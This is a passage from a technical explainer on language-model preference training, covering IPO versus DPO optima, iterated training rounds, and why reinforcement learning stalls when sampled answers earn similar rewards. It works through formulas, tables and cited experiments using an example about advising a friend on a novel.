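$$h=\frac{1}{2\beta}\left(1-e^{-2\beta t}\right),$$

where $t$ is steps multiplied by learning rate. At $\beta=0.1$, IPO turns an even split into a 99% default after 13 units of training, compared with 104 for DPO. After that it levels off at 99.3%, while DPO continues. So IPO isn't necessarily gentler in a short run. Its advantage is that $\beta$, rather than the moment when the developer happens to stop, decides where a long run ends.

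Answer length complicates the comparison further. If log-probabilities are summed over tokens, a target of 5 for two 200-token answers allows each token's log-probability to move by an average of only 0.0125 in either direction. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses sums for DPO but averages over tokens for IPO. With averages, the same target amounts to a total gap of about 1,000 between 200-token answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, uses $\beta=0.1$ in its sample code for IPO, but readers can infer little about the strength of a default from that value unless they also know how the software treats length.

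### What a target for the gap leaves free

Like the DPO loss, the IPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, object that it therefore limits how far the ratio moves from its value under the reference model, but not how far either probability moves.

With unanimous labels, $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, IPO's target makes the honest answer $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as the tactful one. A model meets this target if it gives the honest answer 89.4% of the time, the tactful answer 0.6% and something else 10%. It also meets the target if those figures are 9%, 0.06% and 91%.

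Azar and colleagues give a similar example in their appendix, in which the data cover only two of three possible answers and infinitely many models minimise the loss. Their proof of a unique optimum assumes that the data can contain every answer the reference model might give. No dataset comes close to containing every answer a language model might give, so the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found under DPO remains possible under IPO.

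Proposed remedies add a constraint that the gap alone can't supply. Jiang and colleagues add a term that keeps the probability of the reference model's training examples high, and Hu and colleagues penalise distance from the reference model on answers sampled from it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with another divergence. Divergences of this kind apply a function $f$ to the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, and the paper proves that DPO-style training can prevent displacement only if $f$ is lowest at a ratio of 1 or more. For the KL divergence, $f(t)=t\ln t$ is lowest at about 0.37, so it fails this condition. The paper does not prove that meeting the condition is enough, though its new loss did reduce displacement in experiments.

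### Pulling back, and one target for every pair

Above the target, the slope of the IPO loss changes sign, and training narrows the gap with a pull that grows with the distance from the target. Smoothing also pulls back, but with a slope of at most $\beta\varepsilon$, which is 0.01 at $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

This is useful when training on other prompts has made the gap on a contested question too large, but less welcome when the rejected answer is plainly bad. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 10 makes a dangerous answer about 22,000 times less probable relative to a refusal, and IPO gives that gap the same loss as no change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends IPO for noisy labels and for training over several epochs, which fits contested questions better than plainly bad answers.

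With one label per pair, the target is also the same for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises this uniform target of $\beta h=\tfrac12$, which is the preference margin of a 62% majority. The target is too large for pairs on which people are more evenly split and too small for pairs on which they largely agree.

The objection is strongest if the network can fit each prompt separately. The ten prompts about friends' novels have one label each, six for honesty and four for tact. At $\beta=0.1$, IPO gives 73% honesty on every prompt if all ten share a gap. If each prompt has its own gap, IPO gives 99.3% honesty on six of them and 99.3% tact on the other four. The finite target keeps the model from going further, but it can't recover the disagreement, because a single prompt's label doesn't show it.

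Several newer methods vary the margin from pair to pair. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lists methods that adjust $\beta$ for each batch or adapt a target margin during training, and proposes one that combines the strength of each preference with a learned scale for each prompt. But methods that only add an offset to a logistic loss still set no limit on the gap.

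### How IPO compares on language models

A tuned IPO model does not seem to beat a tuned DPO model on ordinary measures of quality. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and several related methods on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates in each setting. They judged summaries of Reddit posts and answers to general instructions. After tuning, every alternative did about as well as DPO or worse. The results depended most on whether a loss compares the two answers, as DPO and IPO do, or scores each one separately. *ConfPO* (2025) likewise lists IPO among the variants with no consistent advantage over DPO.

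An earlier result is more favourable to IPO. Calandriello and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise news articles, using versions of IPO and DPO that generate new answers during training. A larger language model, PaLM 2, rated the IPO summaries above the DPO ones 60.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across pairs of runs. It rated IPO summaries above those from reinforcement learning 79.1% of the time.

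That lead probably doesn't come from protection against unanimous labels. In these runs a separate preference model estimated $p$ for each pair, and both losses weighted the two labels by $p$ and $1-p$, so DPO also has a finite optimum when the estimate is below 1. The task and the model were also small by current standards, and Calandriello and colleagues caution that the result needs testing on a general chat model.

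They also varied $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10, which is more informative about defaults than the win rates are. At small values the two methods scored about the same against a fixed opponent, but IPO's score fell much faster as $\beta$ grew. The formulas predict this, because at $\beta=10$ a pair with $p=0.95$ has an optimal gap of 0.29 under DPO and 0.045 under IPO, so the IPO model stays much closer to where it started. Still, none of these comparisons measured how often a model gives one answer to a contested question.

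### Online IPO

Ordinary IPO learns from a fixed dataset. In online IPO, the current model generates both answers in each pair, and the preference model labels them. An answer's reward is then its win rate against the model's own current answers, and this changes as the model does. Training settles when

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,p(y\succ\pi)/\beta},$$

where $p(y\succ\pi)$ is the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to an answer drawn from $\pi$. Calandriello and colleagues prove that this is a Nash equilibrium. If two players each supply answers, and each wants raters to prefer its answers while paying a penalty for leaving the reference model, neither can gain by switching away from $\pi$. They also show that the average update equals that of self-play, in which a model trains against a copy of itself.

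Moving online can change the optimum only when a question has at least three possible answers. With two, their win rates differ by $p-\tfrac12$ whatever the model samples, so a 60% majority at $\beta=0.1$ still gives a 73% default.

A variant called IPO-MD draws the answers from a mixture of the current model and the reference model. In the summarisation test, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of online IPO. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO-MD in safety training.

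### The sampled answers shape the optimum

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies what happens to IPO when the sampled answers change but the raters don't. In the four-answer experiment of Azar and colleagues, IPO with equal sampling gives answer 4 a probability of 78% at $\beta=0.1$. Now suppose that 70% of the sampled answers are answer 2, with 10% for each of the others. Answer 1 beats answer 2 in 99% of comparisons, so its win rate rises to 0.79, against 0.73 for answer 4. IPO then gives answer 1 about 65% and answer 4 about 33%. (The preferences are theirs, but this example is not.)

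The paper proves that no fixed sampling distribution ranks the answer that beats every other one first for all sets of preferences that have such an answer. For any particular set that has one, some distribution does rank it first, and this can be a natural distribution that samples better answers more often. Sampling can't reverse the ranking if the answers follow a single order and preferences grow stronger the further apart two answers are in it, as they do under the Bradley–Terry model.

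The strength of the default can be distorted even when the ranking is safe. Suppose raters prefer $A$ to $B$ 60% of the time, and prefer $B$ to a poor answer $C$ 99% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer $A$ to $C$ 99.3% of the time, so comparisons with $C$ barely separate $A$ from $B$. The table shows the result at $\beta=0.1$ with an even reference, calculated from the formula for the optimum.

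| Share of sampled answers that are C | Gap between A and B | A's share of A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.05 | 51% |
| 33% | 0.68 | 66% |
| 0% | 1 | 73% |

As the model improves and produces fewer poor answers, its preference for $A$ over $B$ strengthens, although raters' preferences haven't changed. The paper proves this for cases where raters strongly prefer a few good answers to many poor ones. In this example, DPO's optimum wouldn't change, because the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly, but it would give $A$ 98% throughout.

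### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often train in rounds, collecting new labels on the latest model's answers and sometimes making that model the new reference. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* describes this practice with two numbers. The first, $\alpha$, is the latest model's weight in the next reference, and the original reference gets the remaining weight. The second, $\lambda$, is the share of sampled answers that come from the latest model.

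For two answers, the paper's update reduces to a line of arithmetic. If $L_t$ is the log-odds of honesty over tact in round $t$, and $L_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is their value in the original reference,

$$L_{t+1}=\alpha L_t+(1-\alpha)L_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{2p-1}{2\beta}.$$

With a fixed reference ($\alpha=0$), a 60% majority at $\beta=0.1$ produces a 73% default in every round. If each new model becomes the next reference ($\alpha=1$), IPO's finite targets add up, and every round adds 1 to the log-odds. The default rises from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3% over five rounds, and keeps approaching 100%.

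In between, the log-odds settle at

$$L_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{2p-1}{2\beta(1-\alpha)}.$$

The default is 88% at $\alpha=0.5$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=0.9$. With more answers, $\lambda$ also matters, because sampling from an improving model removes the poor answers that kept the gaps among good ones small. For preferences with a single strong order, the paper proves that training with $\alpha=1$ eventually puts all the probability on the top answer. For smaller $\alpha$, how concentrated the probability becomes depends on $\lambda/(\beta(1-\alpha))$.

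The paper concludes that a more diverse original reference can't fundamentally prevent this, because repeated rounds dilute its influence. The two-answer case suggests a qualification, since the original log-odds keep their full weight in the final result whenever $\alpha$ is below 1, even after repeated rounds. A large majority term may still outweigh them.

Preferences can also run in a circle, with $A$ preferred to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. If each preference is 60/40 and all answers come from the latest model, the paper's condition for the default to keep rotating among the three is

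$$\alpha^2+\frac{0.01}{3\beta^2}>1.$$

At $\beta=0.1$, this happens once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.82. A model trained this way would have a strong default after many of the rounds, but the default would not be the same each time.

The paper tests these predictions on preference tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Each table covers four answers to one prompt. There were 4,924 tables with a strong single order and 118 with cycles, and each was simulated for 3,000 rounds. Raising $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ concentrated the probability in the ordered tables and strengthened the oscillation in the cyclic ones. The simulations apply the exact optimum in every round and involve no language model. A real training round usually stops short of its optimum, so a default would probably build up more slowly than in the simulations, but keeping the original reference would still limit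 how far it can go.

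## Why does reinforcement learning stall when the sampled answers score alike?

In ordinary DPO and IPO, the developer supplies the pairs, so the model still trains on very improbable answers. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from answers it samples itself, so an answer it almost never gives contributes little to training, however good it is.

Suppose preference training has left a model that advises honesty about the friend's novel 99% of the time, and the developer now has a reward that favours tact by $\Delta$. For this argument, let $p$ be the model's own probability of the better answer, here tact, rather than a share of raters. The expected reward is the reward for honesty plus $p\Delta$. Its slope in $L$, the log-odds of tact over honesty, is

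$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{dL}=p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

Supervised fine-tuning on tactful answers would instead maximise $\ln p$, which has a slope of $1-p$. With a reward of 1 for tact and −1 for honesty, $\Delta=2$, and the two methods compare as follows:

| Model's probability of the better answer | Slope, reinforcement learning | Slope, supervised training | Standard deviation of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
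| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.06 |

At $p=0.01$ the supervised slope is 50 times as large as the reinforcement learning slope, because reinforcement learning rarely samples a tactful answer. The average reward is −0.98, so a tactful answer has an advantage of 1.98 and gives the log-odds a push of 1.96, but only one sample in a hundred is tactful. The other 99 are honest answers that score almost exactly the average, and each contributes a push of 0.0002. Supervised training has a tactful answer at every step because someone has written one.

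The reward variance in this example is $\Delta^2p(1-p)$, so the slope equals the variance divided by $\Delta$. The variance is small if the two answers score nearly the same, which does little harm because there is little to gain. It is also small if the model nearly always gives one answer, even if the other would score much higher.

Adding the KL penalty changes the slope to

$$p(1-p)\,(\Delta-\beta h).$$

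This step is a short calculation, not a published result. The bracket is zero at $h=\Delta/\beta$, the optimum derived earlier. The factor $p(1-p)$ determines how long the model takes to reach that optimum but doesn't change where it is.

### A bound for whole language models

A language model can give far more than two answers, and training adjusts its parameters rather than the log-odds directly. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the gradient still shrinks with the spread of the rewards. For a prompt $x$ and rewards between −1 and 1,

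$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\rVert\;\le\;6\,N\,\gamma\;\mathrm{SD}(r)^{2/3}.$$

$V$ is the expected reward for the prompt, and the left side is the size of its gradient with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$. $N$ is the length of the answer in tokens. $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the model's next-token scores are to its parameters, at the most sensitive point in any possible answer. $\mathrm{SD}(r)$, the square root of the reward variance, is the standard deviation of the reward over answers sampled from the current model.

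The average reward does not appear in the bound, so a prompt on which the model does badly can have as small a gradient as one it has mastered. This is because the probabilities add up to one, so training can only move probability from some answers to others. If every likely answer scores −0.9, moving probability among them leaves the average reward unchanged. Moving it to a rare good answer would raise the average a lot, but a small change in the parameters changes an answer's probability in proportion to that probability, which is close to zero for a rare answer.

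The proof makes this precise by splitting the answers into two groups at a threshold distance $c$ from the average score. Answers within $c$ of the average add at most $2N\gamma c$ to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining answers have a total probability of at most $\mathrm{SD}^2/c^2$, so they add at most $4N\gamma\,\mathrm{SD}^2/c^2$. Setting $c=\mathrm{SD}^{2/3}$ makes these bounds $2N\gamma\,\mathrm{SD}^{2/3}$ and $4N\gamma\,\mathrm{SD}^{2/3}$, which sum to $6N\gamma\,\mathrm{SD}^{2/3}$.

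A shorter argument, which Razin and colleagues don't use, gives a tighter bound. The gradient is the average, over sampled answers, of the advantage times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. That last gradient has size at most $2N\gamma$, and the average absolute advantage is at most $\mathrm{SD}(r)$, so

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V\rVert\le 2N\gamma\,\mathrm{SD}(r).$$

*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) also has a bound that is linear in the standard deviation, for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that compares a group of answers to the same prompt.

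These upper limits can be far above the true value. In the two-answer example at $p=0.01$, the published bound is about 2, the shorter argument gives 0.4, and the actual slope is 0.02. Adding a KL penalty changes the analysis little. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) extends the published bound to the KL-regularised objective, measuring the spread after subtracting the penalty from each answer's reward.

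Earlier work had shown that the gradient vanishes when a model gives almost the same output every time. Razin and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much for language models, whose outputs are rarely so predictable. They showed that the gradient also vanishes when the outputs vary but earn similar rewards. A model can word its honest advice about the novel in many ways, but if all of them earn about the same reward, the gradient is tiny.

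### Why Adam and PPO don't escape it

A prompt with little reward variance has almost no influence on training, even with Adam, which rescales updates by the gradient's recent size. Adam would enlarge that prompt's small gradient if each prompt had its own parameters, but prompts share a neural network's parameters, and Adam rescales only their combined gradient. If one prompt pushes a parameter up by 0.5 and another pushes it down by 0.02, the sum is 0.48 upward, and rescaling doesn't change its direction.

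PPO takes several updates on each batch of sampled answers. On the first update, its gradient is the same as the plain policy gradient. Razin and colleagues prove that on later updates the two gradients differ by at most a multiple of the distance between the current model and the model that produced the batch. PPO is designed to keep that distance small, so its gradient is also tiny when the rewards barely vary.

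All of this concerns the exact gradient, which assumes that training averages over every possible answer. Real training uses a handful of samples. If an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, a group of $G$ answers gives no signal when all get the same mark. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability as

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

| Model's probability of a correct answer | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
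|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

*Probability that a group gives no signal.*

More samples make an empty group less likely. They don't enlarge the exact gradient, which stays small at $p=0.01$ however accurately one estimates it.

### Seven text-generation tasks

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation tasks. They used two small language models, GPT-2 for two of the tasks and T5-base for the other five. They trained each model using PPO with Adam and, separately, using supervised learning on reference answers. For most tasks, the reward measured how closely an answer matched a reference text.

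Researchers estimated the spread of rewards by sampling ten answers to each of 5,000 training prompts before any fine-tuning. On three tasks (NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen), the rewards for many prompts had a low average and almost no spread. NarrativeQA asks questions about a passage, and ToTTo asks for a one-sentence description of a table. The pretrained models often just continued the input text, so all ten answers scored about equally badly.

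The table shows the average reward on the training prompts. The last two columns give the correlation, across prompts, between the initial spread of a prompt's rewards and how much training changed its average reward.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Correlation, reinforcement learning | Correlation, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
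| ToTTo | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| CommonGen | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| IWSLT 2017 translation | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DailyDialog conversation | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning did not raise the reward, while supervised training more than quadrupled it. Reinforcement learning did best relative to supervised training on tasks where few prompts had sampled answers that scored alike.

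The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. IMDB has the highest correlation for both methods because most of its low-spread prompts already scored well and had little room to change. CommonGen has the lowest correlation for reinforcement learning, even though it is one of the three affected tasks. The contrast between the methods on NarrativeQA and ToTTo is stronger evidence, since supervised training changed prompts with and without spread by similar amounts.

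Still, supervised training had an advantage unrelated to gradients, because it used the reference answers. PPO had to find good answers by sampling, and it may have failed because it sampled too few.

### Exact gradients stall too

Razin and colleagues removed this problem by switching to classification, where a model has only a few possible answers. They could then compute the exact gradient from the reward of every answer, so reinforcement learning had all the information that supervised training had.

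The experiments used three combinations of network and data: a small network on images of handwritten digits, a ResNet18 on small photographs, and a small BERT language model on pairs of sentences. In the first stage, each example had several labels, five for images and three for sentence pairs, and the network learned to spread its probability roughly evenly over them. In the next stage, each example had one correct label, which earned a reward of 1, while any other label earned −1. For 10% of the examples, the correct label was one the network had not learned to give, so it put nearly all its probability on wrong labels, which all earned the same reward.

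Supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward on all examples. Reinforcement learning did well on 90% of the examples but could not reach a high reward on the remaining 10% in a reasonable time, even in runs of up to 5,000 passes through the data. These runs used Adam, and reinforcement learning did even worse with plain stochastic gradient descent.

The networks were far from certain on the examples where training stalled, since they divided their probability among several wrong labels. This supports the claim that the spread of rewards matters more than the variety of answers.

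Another run raised the reward for a wrong label from −1 to 0.5, so the average reward on these examples started fairly high, but training on them stalled again. The change also cut the reward gap from 2 to 0.5, which would slow training by itself. Even so, the result shows that a decent average reward does not prevent stalling.

### What a little supervised training does

Razin and colleagues then tried to fix the stall in reinforcement learning on NarrativeQA. They raised the learning rate to 10, 100 and 1,000 times its default. They also raised the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely, and added an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more answers.

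| Setting on NarrativeQA | Average training reward |
|---|---|
| Default reinforcement learning | 0.10 |
| Best of three higher learning rates | 0.05 |
| Best of three higher temperatures | 0.08 |
| Best of three entropy bonuses | 0.08 |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 0.54 |

Raising the learning rate, raising the temperature and adding an entropy bonus all failed to help. A higher learning rate enlarges every prompt's gradient by the same factor, so prompts whose answers score alike still contribute little compared with the rest. A higher temperature or an entropy bonus makes the answers more varied, but a language model can write far more bad answers than good ones, so most of the added variety is bad. The same adjustments failed on ToTTo and CommonGen, while supervised training followed by reinforcement learning raised the reward from 0.10 to 0.34 on ToTTo and from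 0.16 to 0.27 on CommonGen.

Most of the improvement on NarrativeQA comes from supervised training, which reached 0.49 without reinforcement learning. Results from a shorter supervised warm-up are better evidence that supervised training also makes reinforcement learning work. After 40% of the usual supervised steps on 1% of the labelled prompts, the model was noticeably worse than after full supervised training. Reinforcement learning then closed almost all of this gap, reaching 96% of the reward it achieved after a full warm-up. The short warm-up had also greatly reduced the number of prompts whose sampled answers received almost the same reward.

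In the standard training sequence, supervised fine-tuning therefore also serves to make good answers probable enough for reinforcement learning to sample and reinforce. If fine-tuning leaves out an acceptable answer, that answer could be very hard to bring back later.

### Confirmation on larger models

GPT-2 and T5-base are tiny by current standards, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use a reward learned from human feedback. Later work has found the loss of signal in much larger models, mostly on tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

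*VL-Rethinker* (2025) trained a model with 72 billion parameters to answer questions about images. Within 256 steps, the share of questions that still gave a training signal had fallen to 20%. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes the same problem in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Its remedies included sampling more answers to each prompt and basing rewards on pass rates, such as those from running code, but about 5% of the groups of answers still had no variance in reward.

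Neither figure measures harm directly. A group of answers that are all correct also has no reward variance, and such groups become more common as a model improves.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that used only such prompts. The researchers trained on 190 mathematics problems for which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, had got either all of 512 sampled answers right or all of them wrong. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update. The two-answer formula predicts this, because with $\Delta=0$ the slope is $-p(1-p)\beta h$, which pulls the model back toward the reference.

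The mechanism therefore holds at scale, but these experiments don't show how often it affects defaults on contested questions, where a learned reward gives graded scores and two answers rarely tie exactly.

### How long it takes to reverse a default

In the two-answer example, one can work out how much training it takes to bring a default back to an even split. Let $s=\ln((1-p)/p)$ be the strength of the default against the better answer. With plain gradient steps on the log-odds and no KL penalty, integrating the two slopes gives

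$$t_{\mathrm{RL}}=\frac{2s+e^{s}-e^{-s}}{\Delta},\qquad t_{\mathrm{supervised}}=s+1-e^{-s},$$

where $t$ is steps multiplied by learning rate, as before. For a strong default, $e^s$ is about $1/p$ and $s$ is about $\ln(1/p)$. Reinforcement learning therefore takes time proportional to $1/p$, and supervised training takes time proportional to $\ln(1/p)$. If the better answer becomes ten times rarer, reinforcement learning takes ten times as long, while supervised training needs only 2.3 more units.

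Razin and colleagues prove the same separation for a linear classifier whose training inputs are at right angles to one another, so that examples don't interfere. Reinforcement learning takes time at least proportional to $1/\mathrm{SD}^2$, while supervised training takes time at most proportional to $\ln(1/\mathrm{SD})$. With rewards of 1 and −1, $\mathrm{SD}^2$ is close to $4p$ when $p$ is small, so the rates agree.

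Now apply this to defaults that DPO has already made extreme. The table starts from an even reference model and takes each default at DPO's optimum for $\beta=0.1$. The developer then wants to return to an even split. For reinforcement learning, the reward favours tact by $\Delta=2$. The last column uses DPO again, with every label now favouring tact and the existing model as the new reference. (The figures follow from the formulas and are not published results.)

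| Labels behind the default | Odds of honesty over tact | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training | DPO with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for honesty | 58 to 1 | 33 | 5 | 91 |
| 70% for honesty | 4,800 to 1 | 2,400 | 9 | 220 |
| 80% for honesty | 1 million to 1 | 520,000 | 15 | 440 |
| Unanimous, smoothing with ε = 0.1 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 1.7 billion | 23 | 1,020 |

Reinforcement learning can undo the default from a 60% majority fairly easily but has almost no chance of undoing the one from an 80% majority. DPO can still reverse the stronger defaults because its initial gradient is $\beta/2$, no matter how rare the tactful answer has become. The reward gap of 2 also favors reinforcement learning, which would take about five times as long with a gap of 0.41, the preference margin of a 60% majority.

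As a default gets stronger, the training needed to reverse it grows much faster than the training needed to build it. With DPO at $\beta=0.1$, building a 99.99% default takes a little over twice as much training as building a 99% one, but bringing it back to an even split with reinforcement learning takes 5,000 units instead of 54.

A short warm-up with supervised training avoids most of this delay. It can raise the share of tactful answers from 0.01% to 10% in about 7 units, and reinforcement learning then needs fewer than 7 more to reach 50%.

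If the developer also keeps the KL penalty and uses the DPO model as the reference, some defaults survive even unlimited training. With $\Delta=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, the optimum shifts the log-odds by 20. The default in the bottom row has a strength of 22, so the model would still advise honesty 88% of the time.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is as small at 99% as at 1%, so reinforcement learning is slow to create an extreme default as well as to remove one. With $\Delta=2$, going from an even split to 99.99% takes 5,000 units, about 20 times what DPO takes at $\beta=0.1$.

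### Where the two-answer model fails

The table assumes that DPO has reached its optimum, but ordinary runs stop well short of it. It also treats honesty and tact as one text each, whereas $p$ should be the total probability of all answers that would earn the higher reward. DPO can make one tactful reply extremely improbable and leave others fairly common, in which case reinforcement learning can still sample and reinforce those.

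Sampling makes the stall worse than the formula predicts. At $p=10^{-6}$, the exact gradient is tiny but positive. However, a tactful answer appears only once per million samples on average, and a run that never samples one gets no training signal toward tact.

One response is to change the objective so that rare successes count for more. *RL2ML* (2026) sets out the relation behind this idea for right-or-wrong rewards:

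$$\nabla\ln p=\frac1p\nabla p.$$

The supervised gradient is the reinforcement-learning gradient divided by $p$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates it by averaging over only the correct samples instead of all of them. With $N$ samples per prompt, this multiplies the exact gradient by

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}.$$

The researchers tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where they could also run exact supervised training. Plain policy gradient made no real progress from low initial success rates, even with many samples per image. The new method came close to supervised training once it had enough samples. It also matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

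However, the multiplier can never exceed $N$. With 16 samples and $p=10^{-6}$, the gradient is 16 times larger, but it would need to be a million times larger. A group with no correct answer still gives no gradient. The method also assumes right-or-wrong rewards, so it doesn't apply directly to graded scores from a reward model.

A third possible answer can make the delay much longer than $1/p$. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two starting points with exact gradients, both of which give an inferior answer a probability of 94%. If the best answer starts at 5% and the middling one at 1%, the model gets close to the optimum within about 100 steps. If those two figures are swapped, it needs more than 7,000, whereas the $1/p$ rule would predict a factor of about five. The extra delay arises because the middling answer is better than average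 and more common than the best one, so it gains probability first, and the best answer initially becomes even rarer. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs problems with a long chain of decisions in which such delays build on one another.

For the novel, the middling answer could be vague praise. If raters slightly prefer it to blunt honesty, reinforcement learning may first make vague praise the new default and reach tactful criticism only much later.

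Shared parameters can help the developer. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a puzzle in which it must find the path from the centre of a network to a given end point. When the network had ten branches of ten points each, the model scored zero throughout, both with a standard policy-gradient method and with three methods meant to help when rewards are scarce. On a version with three branches of three points, which the model solved about 20% of the time at the start, it learned with all four methods.

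The researchers then mixed in an equal number of medium puzzles, which have five branches of five points, and kept the standard method. The model also learned the hard puzzles, solving about 85% of them. Even a model trained only on the medium puzzles solved about 65% of the hard ones. Under the two-answer formula, a hard prompt considered on its own would have produced no progress.

The choice of easier puzzles mattered, because some taught habits that didn't help on the hard one. When the puzzles had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and give up. When each branch had only two points, it learned to look up the answer directly. By analogy, a developer might weaken an extreme default about novels by training on questions about a friend's cooking or singing, where the model still sometimes gives tactful answers. This would work only if the model treats these questions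 as similar to questions about novels.

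## Can an accurate reward model still teach too weakly?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks the same way people do. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the gradient in reinforcement learning depends on how far apart they are, so two reward models with the same accuracy can train a language model at very different speeds.

Suppose a language model gives tactful advice about the friend's novel half the time and blunt advice the other half, and almost never writes an insult. Two reward models score these replies:

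| Reply | How often the model gives it | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactful | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Blunt | 50% | 0 | 0.98 |
| Insulting | almost never | −1 | −1 |

Both reward models rank all three pairs correctly and use the full range from −1 to 1. Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled answers, so it is 0.25 under the first reward model and 0.0001 under the second. Nearly all of the second reward model's range separates the insult from the other replies, which doesn't help because the language model doesn't write insults.

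By the earlier two-answer formula without a KL penalty, going from an even split to 90% tact takes 13 units of training with the first reward model and 664 with the second. With a KL penalty at $\beta=0.1$, training with the second would never reach 90%. Its optimal log-ratio gap is 0.2, which means 55% tact, while the first reward model's is 10, which means 99.995%. A narrow reward spread therefore slows training and weakens the default training would settle on.

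### Bounds on the speed of training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a general limit on speed. Let $t$ be the training time needed to raise the expected reward on some prompt by a fixed amount. Then

$$t\;\ge\;\frac{C}{\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{1/3}},$$

where the average runs over the training prompts and the variance is that of the starting model. $C$ depends on the desired gain, $\beta$, the length of the answers and the network's sensitivity to its parameters. The bound applies to gains in any reward, including the true reward that the reward model is supposed to approximate.

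The 2023 gradient theorem showed that low variance makes the gradient small at a given moment. This alone doesn't mean that training is slow, because the gradient could grow quickly once training began. The new proof rules out such growth by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are also small.

Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum training time, but the actual time can grow faster. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of 2,500, which raises the minimum about 14-fold, but training takes 50 times as long. The paper also has a bound for tabular policies, in which every answer to every prompt has its own adjustable number. That bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the variance, which gives the factor of 50.

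For tabular policies, the paper proves that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if that model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the language model is likely to write. Training can also be fast with a reward model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly, provided it scores one good answer far above the rest. With 1,000 possible answers, such a reward model could have an accuracy as low as 0.2%, and training time would still be at most proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the good answer's starting probability.

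These constructed cases don't show that accurate reward models tend to be slow. A more general version of the theorem shows that both fast and slow reward models exist at almost any level of accuracy. The result also applies only to policy-gradient training. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score, so only the ranking of the answers matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

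The third result, again for tabular policies, is that a reward model can suit one starting model but give nearly the same reward to almost everything another writes. Suppose a good reply about the novel either asks what the friend hopes to hear or praises one chapter before criticising the rest. A reward model gives 1 to the question and −1 to everything else. If a language model asks the question 10% of the time, the reward variance is 0.36. If it asks 0.01% of the time, the variance is 0.0004, even if it often gives the other good reply. The proof uses pairs of starting models like these with the same expected true reward, so the difference in speed isn't due to one being better.

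All three results assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The tabular assumption is stronger, since a tabular policy can't transfer anything from one prompt to another.

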